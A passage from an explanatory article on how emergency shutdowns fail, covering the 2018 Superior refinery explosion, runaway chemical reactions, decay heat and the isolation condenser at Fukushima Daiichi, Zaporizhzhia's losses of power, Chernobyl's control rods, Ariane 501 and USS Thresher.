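The explosion in Superior, Wisconsin, on 26 April 2018 happened while Husky Energy's refinery was shutting down its cracking unit for planned maintenance, as it did about every five years. UOP, which licensed the technology, advised operators to bring the regenerator's pressure about 2 psi (0.14 bar) below the reactor's after stopping the feed. The refinery's own procedure instead specified a regenerator pressure a couple of psi above the reactor's.

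In normal running, the regenerator's pressure should be higher, but for the shutdown the pressure difference had to change direction. One of the lessons that IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, lists from the accident is that transient operations may need different safe limits from normal ones.

The operator at the control board had never shut this unit down before. He stopped the feed at about 5:40 a.m. and closed the slide valves a few minutes later. One valve, also worn after five years of operation, still showed as 2 per cent open. Colleagues went out to tighten it by hand, but by 6:16 the instruments showed no catalyst left in the reactor.

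For almost the whole morning, the operator kept the regenerator's pressure at least 3 psi above the reactor's, and at times 10 psi above. He told the CSB that he would rather "err on the side of caution" than hold an exact 1 psi difference. Because the procedure had the direction of the pressure difference wrong, his extra margin pushed more air towards the fuel.

The air passed through the worn valve into the reactor and travelled with the steam into the main column. There the steam condensed to water, leaving the air behind. A compressor still running pumped the air and the remaining fuel gas into the equipment that separates the lightest products. From about 9 a.m. a valve on the gas outlet stayed shut, and oxygen built up inside.

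The mixture needed about 11 per cent oxygen to explode. CSB calculated that it could have reached that level if just 0.2 per cent of the air entering the regenerator over four hours had got through. Iron sulphide heats up when exposed to oxygen, and deposits of it in the vessels probably ignited the mixture.

The refinery could not have confirmed a steam barrier with the instruments it had. Its gauge measured how far the regenerator's pressure exceeded the reactor's, and showed zero whenever the reactor's was higher. The reactor had no pressure gauge of its own. Both limitations dated from the original design of the early 1960s, and the refinery would probably have discovered them if it had tried to follow UOP's advice.

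Staff at the Superior refinery knew about the Torrance explosion, and the operator switched off Superior's precipitator at about 5:30, before stopping the feed. The staff understood that fuel could flow into the air side, but not that air could flow into the fuel side.

At about 9:58 a.m. two vessels shattered, throwing more than 100 pieces of metal as far as 1,200 feet (370 metres). One piece punctured a tank of hot asphalt, and about 17,000 barrels spilled through the refinery and caught fire around noon. Nobody died, but 36 workers sought medical attention, 11 of them with injuries serious enough for employers to record under US rules. The city evacuated 2,507 residents because of the smoke and in case the fire reached the refinery's hydrofluoric acid. Property damage was about $550 million.

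The explosion could have been much worse. The acid tank stood closer to it than the asphalt tank did, and many workers had just left the area for a scheduled break.

### What a controlled shutdown needs

Operators at Superior were ticking off a written list of steps. The shutdown seemed to be going to plan, and they were about two hours from inserting the blind that would have separated the reactor from the main column. Following the steps in order is therefore not enough. Before starting each step, operators also need to measure the barrier itself to confirm that the previous step has produced the condition the new one depends on.

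The procedure also needs hold points, where work stops until someone has confirmed the condition. If the condition is not met, the procedure needs a way to return to the previous stable state or move to a different safe one. The table applies this to a shortened version of UOP's sequence, with illustrative responses in the last column.

| Step | Confirm before going on | Measure | If the condition is not met |
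|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the feed and add steam | Reactor pressure is above the pressure on both sides | Pressure differences between the vessels | Add steam or lower the regenerator's pressure |
| Purge the main column with gas and stop the compressors | Oxygen is too low for the gas to burn | Oxygen content | Increase the purge and find the leak |
| Stop the catalyst and close the slide valves | Leakage is no greater than the steam barrier can handle | Pressure differences, and any catalyst level the plan relies on | Treat the valve as open and keep people away |
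| Insert the blind | The reactor and column are clear of fuel and the regenerator is cool | Gas content and temperature | Keep the steam barrier and wait |

At Torrance, the open joint was a natural hold point. A rule against continuing without a measured catalyst level would have settled the manager's question in advance. Operators tried to go back by restoring the steam, but only after gas alarms had sounded, so a plan for going back also needs a trigger that comes early enough. CSB argues that a low pressure difference between the reactor and the main column should have led to a full shutdown, either automatically or through a required operator action.

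Most protection during these shutdowns depends on people following instructions, which CSB considers weaker than protection built into the equipment. The instructions therefore need testing too. The ExxonMobil engineers in Chemical Processing describe how a team can go through a procedure and ask whether an error at each step could have serious consequences. Prompts such as "who", "when" and "how long" help the team find gaps. An analysis of 27 such reviews in 2008 covered about 1,200 findings.

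By the time of the article, more than 90 per cent of ExxonMobil's manufacturing sites had completed a first round. Teams using the method are also supposed to look for missing procedures, but five years later Torrance still had no procedure for operating in Safe Park.

### What an emergency trip leaves unchecked

An emergency trip cannot pause at hold points, because the delay might be more dangerous than an imperfect shutdown. It acts on many parts of the plant at once and leaves them in whatever condition results. AIChE (2024) warns that valves and equipment may be in a different condition after an emergency shutdown than after a normal one, and calls for a broader readiness review than the usual safety review before start-up.

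The Torrance accident began with a trip of this kind. Closing the slide valves without first testing whether they sealed was a reasonable response to a shaking turbine. But the refinery then needed to test them before relying on Safe Park for two days, and certainly before opening equipment.

### When stopping the cooling makes things worse

For some chemical reactors, switching everything off is the wrong response from the start. An exothermic reaction gives off heat, which makes the reaction go faster. Cooling water carries the heat away, and an agitator, or stirrer, moves the liquid past the cooled surfaces. If a trip stops either one, the temperature can climb until the reaction runs away.

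Many reactions roughly double in speed with every 10°C rise. If a batch without cooling starts to warm by 1°C a minute, the first 10 degrees take about seven minutes, the next 10 less than four, and the 10 after that less than two. Stopping the agitator can also let unreacted ingredients collect in layers, which may react all at once when someone restarts it.

A safe shutdown for such a reactor keeps the cooling and stirring running and stops the reaction by other means. Clarke describes a plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, that made the plastic PVC. If a batch overheated, the operator would adjust the cooling, then add an inhibitor, a chemical that slows the reaction, and then release gas. As a last resort, operators could open a valve at the bottom and connect the reactor to an empty one, which helped mix in the inhibitor and gave the contents more room.

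An interlock kept that valve closed when the reactor was under pressure, so the plant had a bypass for emergencies. In 2004 a worker cleaning one reactor apparently went to another by mistake and used the bypass to open its valve in the middle of a batch. The escaping gas exploded and killed five people.

Chemicals can also react out of control in equipment that has been out of use for weeks. In 2002, a distillation column at First Chemical in Pascagoula, Mississippi, had been on standby for five weeks with 1,200 gallons of mononitrotoluene still inside. Steam leaked through manual valves and heated the liquid until it decomposed and exploded, injuring three workers. The CSB advises plants to keep monitoring the temperature and pressure of equipment on standby, and to specify in advance when operators must empty it and shut it down.

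## Fukushima Daiichi: a reactor that was shut down and still melted

Three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan melted in March 2011, although all three had shut down correctly. They were still producing heat, like the chemical reactors that need cooling after their feed stops.

A scram, the rapid shutdown of a reactor, pushes neutron-absorbing control rods into the core. In a running reactor, each splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons that split others. The rods absorb enough neutrons to end that chain reaction within seconds, though at Chernobyl they briefly sped it up. The fragments of the split nuclei, called fission products, are mostly unstable. They keep decaying and giving off heat, which the control rods cannot stop.

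### How much heat is left

The physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner worked out an approximation for this decay heat in the 1940s:

*P*/*P*₀ = 0.0622 [*t*^−0.2 − (*t* + *T*)^−0.2]

*P*₀ is the reactor's power before shutdown, *P* is the decay heat, *t* is the time since shutdown and *T* is the time the reactor had been running, both in seconds. The first term falls quickly and then slowly, because short-lived fission products decay first. The second term corrects for the running time, because a reactor that has run only briefly contains fewer long-lived fission products.

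Units 2 and 3 at Fukushima Daiichi each produced 2,381 megawatts (MW) of heat at full power. One hour after shutdown, a unit that had run for a year would still produce about 1 per cent of that, or 24 MW, from radioactive decay. The two terms in the decay-heat formula are then 0.194 and 0.032, which gives 0.0622 × (0.194 − 0.032) ≈ 0.01.

| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat | Water boiled off per hour |
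|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.5% | 61 MW | 97 tonnes |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 24 MW | 38 tonnes |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 10.6 MW | 17 tonnes |
| 1 week | 0.24% | 5.7 MW | 9 tonnes |
| 30 days | 0.13% | 3.1 MW | 5 tonnes |

The last column assumes water already at boiling point and at atmospheric pressure, where boiling away a tonne takes about 2.26 gigajoules. The 10.6 MW of heat after a day is 38 gigajoules an hour, enough to boil away 17 tonnes. Replacing that water takes less than five litres a second, which a fire engine can pump easily if the pressure in the reactor is low enough to let the water in.

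A scrammed reactor is therefore in a safe state only while something carries this heat away.

### 11 March 2011

The earthquake struck at 14:46. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running, and Units 4, 5 and 6 were down for maintenance. By 14:47 all of Unit 1's control rods were fully inserted, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's timeline, *Unit 1 Sequence of Events*. Units 2 and 3 also shut down automatically, as designed. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, but emergency diesel generators started within about a minute.

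The main tsunami wave, 14 to 15 metres high, arrived about 50 minutes after the earthquake. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for 6.1 metres at most. The water disabled most of the diesel generators, nearly all the switchgear that distributed their power, and the pumps that used seawater to carry heat away. Two air-cooled generators were above the water, but their switchboards were in a basement and flooded. At 15:37 Unit 1 lost all its alternating current, the supply that runs large pumps.

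Units 1, 2 and 4 then lost direct current, the battery supply for instruments and control circuits, because their batteries were in basements that flooded. Unit 3's batteries were half a floor higher and survived. Unit 6 still had a working generator, which staff also used to bring Unit 5 under control.

Each unit had two emergency generators, so that it would still have power if one failed. The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 technical assessment, concludes that the emergency power supply formally met the agency's requirements, but that nobody had adequately evaluated the risk of a common-cause failure from an event such as this flood.

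### Unit 1's isolation condenser

Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, a cooling system that should have coped with the loss of the unit's pumps. It consists of a tank of water above the reactor with tubes running through it. According to the American Nuclear Society (ANS), steam from the reactor condenses in the tubes and returns as water by natural circulation. The tank water slowly boils away into the open air. The system needs no pump, but its valves must be open.

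Unit 1 had two of these condensers, A and B, and their tanks held enough water for about ten hours. Together they could remove heat at up to 6 per cent of the reactor's full power, which was several times the decay heat within minutes of the scram. Both started automatically at 14:52. The reactor's pressure fell from about 71 bar to about 40 bar in 11 minutes, and the operators stopped both condensers.

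TEPCO says the operators did so to keep the reactor from cooling faster than 55°C an hour, the limit in its procedures. The operators told a Japanese parliamentary investigation commission that they were checking for a leak because the pressure was falling so fast. *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014), by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, quotes the commission's view that TEPCO's explanation made no sense. Either way, stopping was reasonable while the plant had power. The operators then ran condenser A in short bursts by opening and closing one valve, 3A. They closed it for the last time at 15:34, about two minutes before the main wave.

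### The valve rule

The condenser's pipes carried reactor steam out of the containment, the strong vessel around the reactor that holds in radioactive material. A broken pipe outside would have let steam escape and drained water from the reactor, so each pipe had valves on both sides of the containment wall and a detector to close them if the pipe broke.

The detector compared the pressure on the inside and outside of a bend in the pipe. The difference grows as the fluid flows faster, so a very large one means the pipe has probably broken. The designers used de-energize-to-trip logic, as on the refinery vessel. If the detector lost its direct current, it could no longer detect a break, so the control circuit sent the same "close" signal as it would for a break.

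Unlike the refinery's shutdown valve, these valves had electric motors instead of springs, and a motor-driven valve stays where it is when its motor loses power. The rule could therefore close a valve only if the detector lost power before the motor did. The Nuclear Regulation Authority traced the wiring and visited the site to work out which valves had closed.

| Valve | Location and motor supply | Condenser A | Condenser B |
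|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | Inside the containment, alternating current | Position unknown | Probably stayed open |
| 2 | Outside, direct current | Closed after the detector lost power | Closed after the detector lost power |
| 3 | Outside, direct current | Operators closed it at 15:34 | Operators closed it at 15:03 |

The uncertainty about condenser A's inner valves matters because nobody could operate them without alternating current. A government committee concluded that they had almost fully closed, leaving too little steam flow for proper cooling. SCJ (2017), a report from members of the Science Council of Japan, also estimates that they were almost completely closed and that the condenser did not work from then on. NEI Magazine reports physical evidence from TEPCO that they had not shut fully. In October 2011 the condenser's tank was 65 per cent full, down from a normal 80, so some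 steam had reached it.

The parliamentary commission disagreed with the government committee and argued that the valves inside could not have closed. It reasoned that a plant with alternating current can recharge its batteries, so it would not have lost direct current first. The regulator rejected that argument because a flooded direct-current panel stops working even if the chargers are running. The commission's own explanation was that hydrogen from the damaged core had blocked the condenser's tubes. The regulator left the question of condenser A open.

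The valve rule was only one reason the cooling stopped. Valve 3A was already shut, and the operators could not reopen it from the control room without direct current. But when some power returned that evening, opening 3A would have been enough to restart the condenser if the other three valves had stayed open. If the wave had arrived two or three minutes earlier, the rule could have cut off a working condenser.

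*Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* calls the arrangement "fail-dangerous" in that situation. The rule was sensible for a more ordinary fault, a blown fuse in the detector circuit. The plant would still have had its pumps and could have managed without the condenser, while an unmonitored pipe might have leaked. In a blackout the pumps don't work, so the reactor certainly needs the condenser, while a broken pipe is only a possibility. An earthquake makes the choice harder because it can break pipes and cut power at the same time, but the designers still used the same response for a blown fuse and a blackout, which needed opposite ones.

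### What the operators could see

The loss of direct current also put out the lamps that showed the valves' positions. At 17:15 technical staff calculated that the water would fall below the top of the fuel in about an hour. At about 18:18 a few lamps came back on for unknown reasons and showed that valves 2A and 3A were closed. The operators inferred that the break detector had lost power, and they opened both valves.

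The operators saw steam coming from the condenser's exhaust and told the site's emergency centre that the condenser was working. By 18:25 the steam had stopped. They considered several explanations, including closed inner valves, a broken pipe and an empty tank, and closed valve 3A again. An empty tank was unlikely, because condenser A had run for less than half an hour and had enough water for about ten hours. They reopened the valve at 21:30 and saw steam again, but it stopped once more.

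The readings that returned later were misleading. Workers used batteries they had carried to the control room to power a water-level gauge, which showed the level above the fuel at 21:19 and rising by 22:00. Such gauges compare the weight of water in the reactor with the weight in a reference pipe, so they read too high if the pipe boils dry, as it probably did. Radiation in the reactor building, already too strong for workers to enter by 21:51, was better evidence of the fuel's condition.

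Meanwhile, staff were more worried about Unit 2. Shortly after 21:00 they estimated that its fuel would be uncovered by 21:40, and the government ordered people within three kilometres to leave. Unit 2's cooling was working, but nobody confirmed that until 02:55. By then the pressure in Unit 1's containment had reached 8.4 bar, above its limit of 5.28 bar.

Unit 1's fuel melted, and hydrogen from the overheated metal around it exploded in the reactor building on the afternoon of 12 March.

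### Units 2 and 3

Units 2 and 3 had a different emergency system, a pump that was driven by the reactor's own steam and needed direct current only for control. Unit 2's pump was running when the batteries flooded, and it kept running without control for nearly three days. According to the IAEA, the water rose until some of it entered the pump's turbine, which slowed the pump and kept the water level roughly steady. Largely by luck, Unit 2's pump kept working after the same loss of power that helped to disable Unit 1's condenser.

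The pump eventually stopped, and investigators have not established why. Before operators could replace it with low-pressure pumps, they had to lower the reactor's pressure by opening relief valves, which needed direct current and compressed gas. They used portable batteries to supply the current, but the delay contributed to the fuel damage.

Unit 3 kept its batteries, and operators rationed the power. Its first steam-driven pump worked for about 20 hours, and then a second one started automatically. On 13 March, operators stopped the second pump to switch to a diesel fire pump, but then could not lower the reactor's pressure enough for the fire pump to work. The batteries were too flat to restart either steam-driven pump. Within two hours the pressure had climbed to about 74 bar. As at Torrance and Superior, a hold point would have helped, by requiring operators to confirm that the new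 cooling could reach the reactor before they stopped the old.

Unit 3's building exploded on 14 March and Unit 4's on 15 March. Unit 4 had no fuel in its reactor, but the regulator concluded that hydrogen from Unit 3 had flowed into its building through a shared exhaust system.

### Passive cooling, portable equipment and vents

Engineers have responded with designs and equipment that depend less on the plant's own power. Passive cooling uses gravity, natural circulation or evaporation instead of pumps. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to stay cool for 72 hours without AC power or operator action. The valves that start its emergency heat exchanger open when they lose power or compressed air, so cooling starts by default.

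Older plants have added portable pumps and generators. In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants to prepare for an indefinite loss of all alternating current. The plants rely first on installed equipment, then on portable equipment stored on site, and later on deliveries from national depots. Portable equipment also needs a working connection to the plant. The first power truck reached Fukushima Daiichi at about 22:00 on the day of the earthquake, but flooding had ruined most of the panels workers could have connected it to.

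Hardened vents are strong pipes that release steam outdoors when it builds up in the containment because nothing is removing the heat. This lowers the pressure and can remove hydrogen. Fukushima Daiichi had vents, but the valves were hard to open without power. The site's head ordered preparations for venting at 00:06 on 12 March, and operators partly opened the first valve by hand at about 09:15, after waiting for nearby residents to leave. The two who opened it each received a radiation dose of 25 millisieverts, about ten years' worth of natural background. In 2013 the American regulator ordered plants with similar containments to install vents that operators can use even after fuel has melted.

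A water tank can cool a reactor passively only until it runs dry. Removing the first three days' decay heat from a 2,381 MW reactor by boiling takes about 1,200 tonnes of water. But three days after shutdown the reactor gives off less than a third of the heat it did after one hour, so a smaller pump can take over.

Passive cooling can also make the remaining job easier. Unit 1's diesel fire pump could deliver water at only about 8 bar, so it could not force water into a reactor at 69 bar, but it could have topped up the condenser's tank, which was open to the air. With the valves open and the pump working, cooling could have lasted much longer than the ten hours. The objection is right that someone still has to bring water, fuel or power before the time runs out.

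### Zaporizhzhia

At the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces have held since March 2022, bringing in fuel or power can require a ceasefire. Its six reactors stopped generating electricity in September 2022 and are now in cold shutdown, with their cooling water below boiling point. The plant still needs electricity to cool the nuclear fuel in the reactors and storage pools.

The Zaporizhzhia plant had no external power from 23 September to 23 October 2025 and relied on diesel generators. In June 2026, crews repaired its main power line but could not return it to use because a substation 100 kilometres away was damaged (World Nuclear News, *Substation damage delaying operation of repaired Zaporizhzhia power line, says IAEA*, 2026). That left the plant with one smaller line. It lost external power again for 18 days in August and September (World Nuclear News, *Zaporizhzhia reconnected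 to external power after 18 days*, 2026).

The smaller line failed again on 25 November 2026, causing the plant's 28th complete loss of external power since the invasion. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that four of the plant's 19 emergency generators started automatically. To save fuel, staff later shut down two of them. They also turned off the site's heating and all the reactor cooling pumps, leaving only the pumps for two storage pools running. Temperatures stayed within limits but were rising, so the IAEA expected staff to restart pumps from time to time.

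That would have been impossible at Fukushima in the first days. The Way-Wigner formula is less reliable over several years, but it gives a 3,000 MW reactor 30 MW of decay heat an hour after shutdown and roughly 0.2 MW after four years. Staff at Zaporizhzhia therefore have much longer to act if cooling stops.

Nineteen generators provide plenty of redundancy against mechanical breakdown, but they all depend on diesel deliveries to the same site. In late November the IAEA estimated that the plant had enough diesel to run two generators for more than ten days. On 1 December the plant reported receiving 100 tonnes, its first delivery since March, according to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026).

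Repair crews could reach the line only after the IAEA negotiated a local ceasefire, the ninth of the war. External power returned on 5 December, but the main line was still out of service, so the plant again depended on a single connection to the grid.

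## Chernobyl, Ariane 501 and USS Thresher: emergency stops that helped cause the loss

At Fukushima Daiichi the scram worked, and the reactors melted because their cooling later failed. At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, the scram itself raised the reactor's power in April 1986. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up after the same error shut down both of its guidance units. The nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963, probably after a reactor shutdown removed the propulsion it needed to surface.

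### Chernobyl: a reactor that sped up as its water boiled

A reactor's power is steady when each generation of neutrons causes as many fissions as the one before. Reactivity is (*k* − 1)/*k*, where *k* is the number of fissions caused by one generation divided by the number caused by the previous one. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative.

Well under 1 per cent of the neutrons emerge seconds after the fission that produced them. Physicists call this share beta (β). While reactivity is below β, the chain reaction depends on these late neutrons, so power grows slowly enough for control rods to regulate it. Above β, the reaction can sustain itself without them, and power can multiply many times within a second.

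Chernobyl's Unit 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet design with 1,660 fuel channels running through a stack of graphite 7 metres high. The graphite slowed the neutrons, making them more likely to split uranium. Water flowing through the channels carried away heat and absorbed some neutrons. Steam absorbs far fewer, so extra boiling could raise the reactivity, producing more heat and more boiling.

The designers had calculated that losing all the water would eventually shut the reactor down. Later calculations, starting in 1980, showed that it would add about 5β of reactivity. Both results come from the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a review by the agency's safety advisory group with two Soviet reports attached.

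### Why the rods first raised the reactivity

Most of the control rods entered the core from above. Each had an absorbing section with a 4.5-metre length of graphite, called a displacer, hanging below it. When the absorber was out, the displacer took up space in the channel that water would otherwise have filled. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the displacer increased each rod's effect on the reaction.

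But the displacer was shorter than the core. When a rod was fully out, its graphite hung in the middle, with 1.25 metres of water each above and below it. On a scram, the absorber entered at the top and lowered the reactivity there, but at the bottom the graphite pushed out the water and the reactivity rose.

The rods also moved slowly, sinking at 0.4 metres a second through narrow, water-filled channels that damped their movement. They took 18 seconds to go all the way in. The graphite took about three seconds to fill the gap at the bottom.

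The total rose or fell depending on where the neutrons were in the core. On the night of the accident, the top and bottom halves behaved almost like separate reactors. Xenon-135, a strong neutron absorber that builds up for hours after a reactor reduces power, had accumulated most heavily in the middle and weakened the link between them. The graphite could therefore speed up the reaction at the bottom while the absorbers slowed it at the top.

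### The operating reactivity margin

A rod well inside the core did not have this flaw, because its graphite had already reached the bottom. The danger therefore depended on how many rods were fully out. The operators' nearest measure of this was the operating reactivity margin, which expressed the absorption still in the core as an equivalent number of fully inserted rods.

A Soviet commission's 1991 report to the nuclear regulator gives calculations of how a scram would change reactivity at different margins. At a margin of about 30 rods, the scram reduced reactivity strongly. At 15 rods it removed less than 1β in the first six seconds, and at 7 rods it added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

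The rules required the chief engineer's permission to run with a margin below 26 rods, and a shutdown at 15. Staff thought these limits were meant to keep the power evenly distributed, and were not told in any document that a low margin could reverse the effect of a scram. By 15 rods, when the rules required a shutdown, the shutdown system was already weak. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result.

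The commission also describes how a reactor could have reached the same condition without any staff error. After an automatic power reduction from full power, xenon could have brought the margin below 15 rods in about an hour. Any attempt to complete the shutdown could then have repeated the accident.

### What happened at 01:23:40

The Chernobyl staff were testing whether a turbine still spinning after its steam stopped could power cooling pumps until the emergency diesels took over. The grid controller made them wait at half power for about nine hours. At 00:28, as they were reducing power again, the reactor's thermal power fell unexpectedly from about 500 MW to about 30 MW, compared with 3,200 MW at full power. Xenon built up at this low level, so the operators had to withdraw control rods to raise the power again. They settled at 200 MW, although the test plan called for 700 MW.

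| Time, 26 April | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:22:30 | The computer records the reactor's condition; calculations after the accident put the margin at 6 to 8 rods |
| 01:23:04 | The test begins: steam to the turbine stops, and four of the eight main pumps start to slow |
| 01:23:40 | An operator presses the emergency shutdown button, AZ-5 |
| 01:23:43 | Alarms show that the power is too high and rising too fast |
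| 01:23:47 | Flow through the pumps drops sharply and pressure climbs |
| 01:23:49 | An alarm shows rising pressure around the fuel channels, a sign that one has burst |
| 01:24 | The log records severe shocks and rods that have stopped short of the bottom |

Reactor power peaked at between 140 and 400 times its full level, according to an overview in Nuclear Engineering International. The fuel broke up and mixed with the cooling water, producing steam that burst the channels and lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover. The control rods jammed about halfway down. Two workers died from the explosion, and acute radiation sickness killed another 28 people.

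### Two and a half years' warning

Engineers had observed the rods' effect in late 1983, while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Unit 4 at Chernobyl. The Kurchatov Institute, the design's scientific manager, warned that a scram at reduced power might add reactivity and that closer study would probably find other dangerous situations. The start-up teams proposed limiting the full withdrawal of rods and introducing a new rod without the water column at the bottom.

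The chief designer told the other plants that he would restrict how many rods could be fully out, but nobody imposed the restriction. It might not have been enough anyway, because it allowed 150 rods fully out if the others were at least half a metre in, and the commission found that this would still have let the reaction in the lower core speed up. According to the IAEA, people widely believed that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur.

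### What set off the explosion

In 1986 Soviet officials told the IAEA that the operators had caused the accident through an improbable series of rule violations, and did not mention the rods' effect. The agency's advisory group accepted that account at first. In 1992 it shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design and called the scram "probably a decisive contributory factor", but said that nobody knew for certain what had started the power surge.

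The main alternative explanation is that boiling started the power surge. As four pumps slowed, less water reached the core, more of it turned to steam, and the steam raised the reactivity. The recordings are evidence against this. The flow fell by only 10 to 15 per cent in the 35 seconds before the shutdown, the automatic control rods could compensate, and the commission found no rise in power until someone pressed the shutdown button.

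Calculations are less conclusive. In three separate Soviet models, power shifted to the bottom of the core once the rods moved, but the peak was 3.5, 9 or 80 times the starting power, depending on the model. None reproduced the alarms that came three seconds after the button was pressed. The institute that designed the reactor calculated the lowest peak and concluded that something besides the rods must have contributed.

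Chan and Dastur (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Positive Scram Reactivity to Neutronic Decoupling in the RBMK-1000*, found that a scram adds reactivity if there are more neutrons at the top and bottom of the core than in the middle, and removes it if they peak in the middle. The recorded neutron distribution at Chernobyl had two peaks.

*A simplified analysis of the Chernobyl accident* (Mercier, Yang and colleagues, 2021) simulated a block of seven fuel channels and two control channels. Starting to insert the rods raised *k* by 0.40 per cent with xenon in the upper half of the core and lowered it by 0.34 per cent without xenon. The model has about twice as many control rods per fuel channel as the real reactor, so the change of sign is better evidence than the size of the effect.

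Landeyro and Buccafurni (1991) calculated that boiling supplied most of the reactivity in the Chernobyl accident and the rods only a little. The rods could still have started the accident, because a small initial rise in power could have caused the boiling.

Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had planned the test, was in the control room. In a 1991 article for Nuclear Engineering International, he argued that the reactor's design was the sole cause of the accident, and said that an operator pressed the emergency stop button calmly, with no warning signals showing. He had gone to prison over the accident and had a strong motive to defend the staff, but the official reviews later supported several of his points. No rule forbade running below 700 MW, and the staff had permission to disconnect the emergency cooling. They had also disabled a trip that would have shut the reactor down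 when the turbine stopped. Dyatlov says this trip would only have brought the explosion forward by 36 seconds, and the advisory group agrees that it might well have destroyed the reactor.

In a 1995 reply to the advisory group in Nuclear Engineering International, Dyatlov added that earlier scrams had sometimes set off power alarms that staff dismissed as false because they could not explain them. If he is right, the effect had already occurred during ordinary operation.

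The advisory group still faulted the staff for changing the test's power level on the spot, while the reactor was in a very different condition from the one they had planned for. That criticism is fair, but people often need a shutdown system after they have made mistakes, so it has to work then.

### What changed in the rods

Within about six weeks, the authorities announced that plants would reset the upper stops to keep the long rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core. This cheap measure removed the water column at the bottom and could have been ordered in 1983. Other changes followed more slowly.

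| | April 1986 | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Water below the graphite with the rod out | 1.25 m | None |
| Time for full insertion | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Separate fast-acting rods | None | 24, fully in within 2.5 seconds |
| Minimum operating reactivity margin | 15 rods | 30 rods |
| Reactivity added by losing all the water | About 5β | About 1β |

The fast rods meet much less resistance because they move through gas, with only a thin film of water cooling the channel wall. The last improvement came mainly from 80 to 90 fixed absorbers in the core and a higher margin during normal operation.

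### Ariane 501: two units and one error

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems, which use gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out which way a rocket is pointing and how it is moving. They ran in parallel with identical hardware and software, so that one could take over if the other failed. On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, the rocket veered off course at an altitude of about 3,700 metres and exploded. The European Space Agency's summary, *Ariane 501* (1996), gives these facts.

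The error arose in a routine for aligning the units before launch. It had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because Ariane 4 had once needed it to. The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which cannot go above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit.

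Each unit registered an error and shut down its processor, as specified. The two shutdowns came about one data cycle apart, according to BTW Media. The rocket's main computer then read a diagnostic message from one of the failed units as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

Shutting down is a sensible response to a random hardware fault, because the other unit will almost certainly still be working and a unit that has shut down cannot send wrong data to the main computer. The inquiry board found that the Ariane programme had designed its error handling for such faults. But both units ran the same program on the same flight data, so *b*, the shared fraction in the refinery formulas, was effectively 1. A backup with different software, as used in aircraft, might have kept working.

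The board was concerned that the design allowed, and even required, a software error to halt a processor that the rocket needed in flight. The units could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's attitude. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* therefore recommends that no sensor be allowed to stop sending "best-effort data", and that no software function run in flight unless the rocket needs it. ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* lists, among the corrective measures, no longer shutting down the processor when it detects a fault.

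The drawback of that rule is that a broken gyroscope's best-effort data may be worse than none, so the unit has to mark the data as doubtful and the main computer needs some way of checking it. On Ariane 501, continuing to send data would have been easy to justify, because the number that overflowed was no longer needed to steer.

The board blamed errors in specifying and designing the software. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, instead attributes the loss to a failure of system engineering. His view fits the history well. The same routine had worked on Ariane 4, but nobody had put Ariane 5's trajectory into the units' specification, and full-system tests used simulated outputs in place of the real units. Protecting that one conversion would have saved the flight, but a different shared error could still have shut down both units.

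### USS Thresher: losing the way up

Thresher was the first of a new class of American attack submarines that could dive deeper than earlier ones. A submarine in trouble can blow water out of its ballast tanks with compressed air, or drive itself upwards with its engines. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, senior officers knew that Thresher's air system was too weak to bring it up if it was flooding near its maximum test depth. Nuclear propulsion was therefore the only way to recover from flooding at that depth.

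Thresher's scram procedure cut off its main propulsion. After a reactor shutdown, the crew had to close off the steam to the engine room, which stopped the main engines and the generators that made most of the alternating current, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. This protected the reactor from the rapid cooling that drawing steam would cause. But a reactor still holds considerable heat when it scrams and continues to produce decay heat, as the Fukushima reactors did, so a crew that kept the steam flowing could have kept propulsion for a short time.

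All 129 people aboard USS Thresher died during a test dive on 10 April 1963, so nobody could describe the last minutes. The depth of the dive, the weak ballast system and the written procedure are documented, but the scram is not. The Navy's court of inquiry inferred it from signs that the reactor's coolant pumps had stopped seven minutes before the hull imploded.

The cause of the scram is even less certain. The Navy believes that a pipe probably burst and that electrical problems then led to the shutdown, according to a news report reproduced on Subsim. Thresher had more than 3,000 large silver-brazed pipe joints in critical systems. When the shipyard tested 145 that it had not worked on, 14 per cent failed, the U.S. Naval Institute reports. According to the same article, the joints are unlikely to have caused major flooding, and running the coolant pumps at fast speed, an unreliable setting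 for such a dive, may have contributed to their stopping.

According to an analysis of underwater sound recordings, in a letter posted on NavSource, the electrical failure came first. In this account, the main electrical circuit failed at 9:11 after two minutes of unstable frequency, the coolant pumps stopped, and the reactor scrammed at once.

In both accounts, the reactor scrammed before Thresher lost propulsion, so the case against the procedure holds whichever failure came first. But it depends on the scram having happened, and nobody can show that a few more minutes of steam would have been enough for the submarine to reach the surface.

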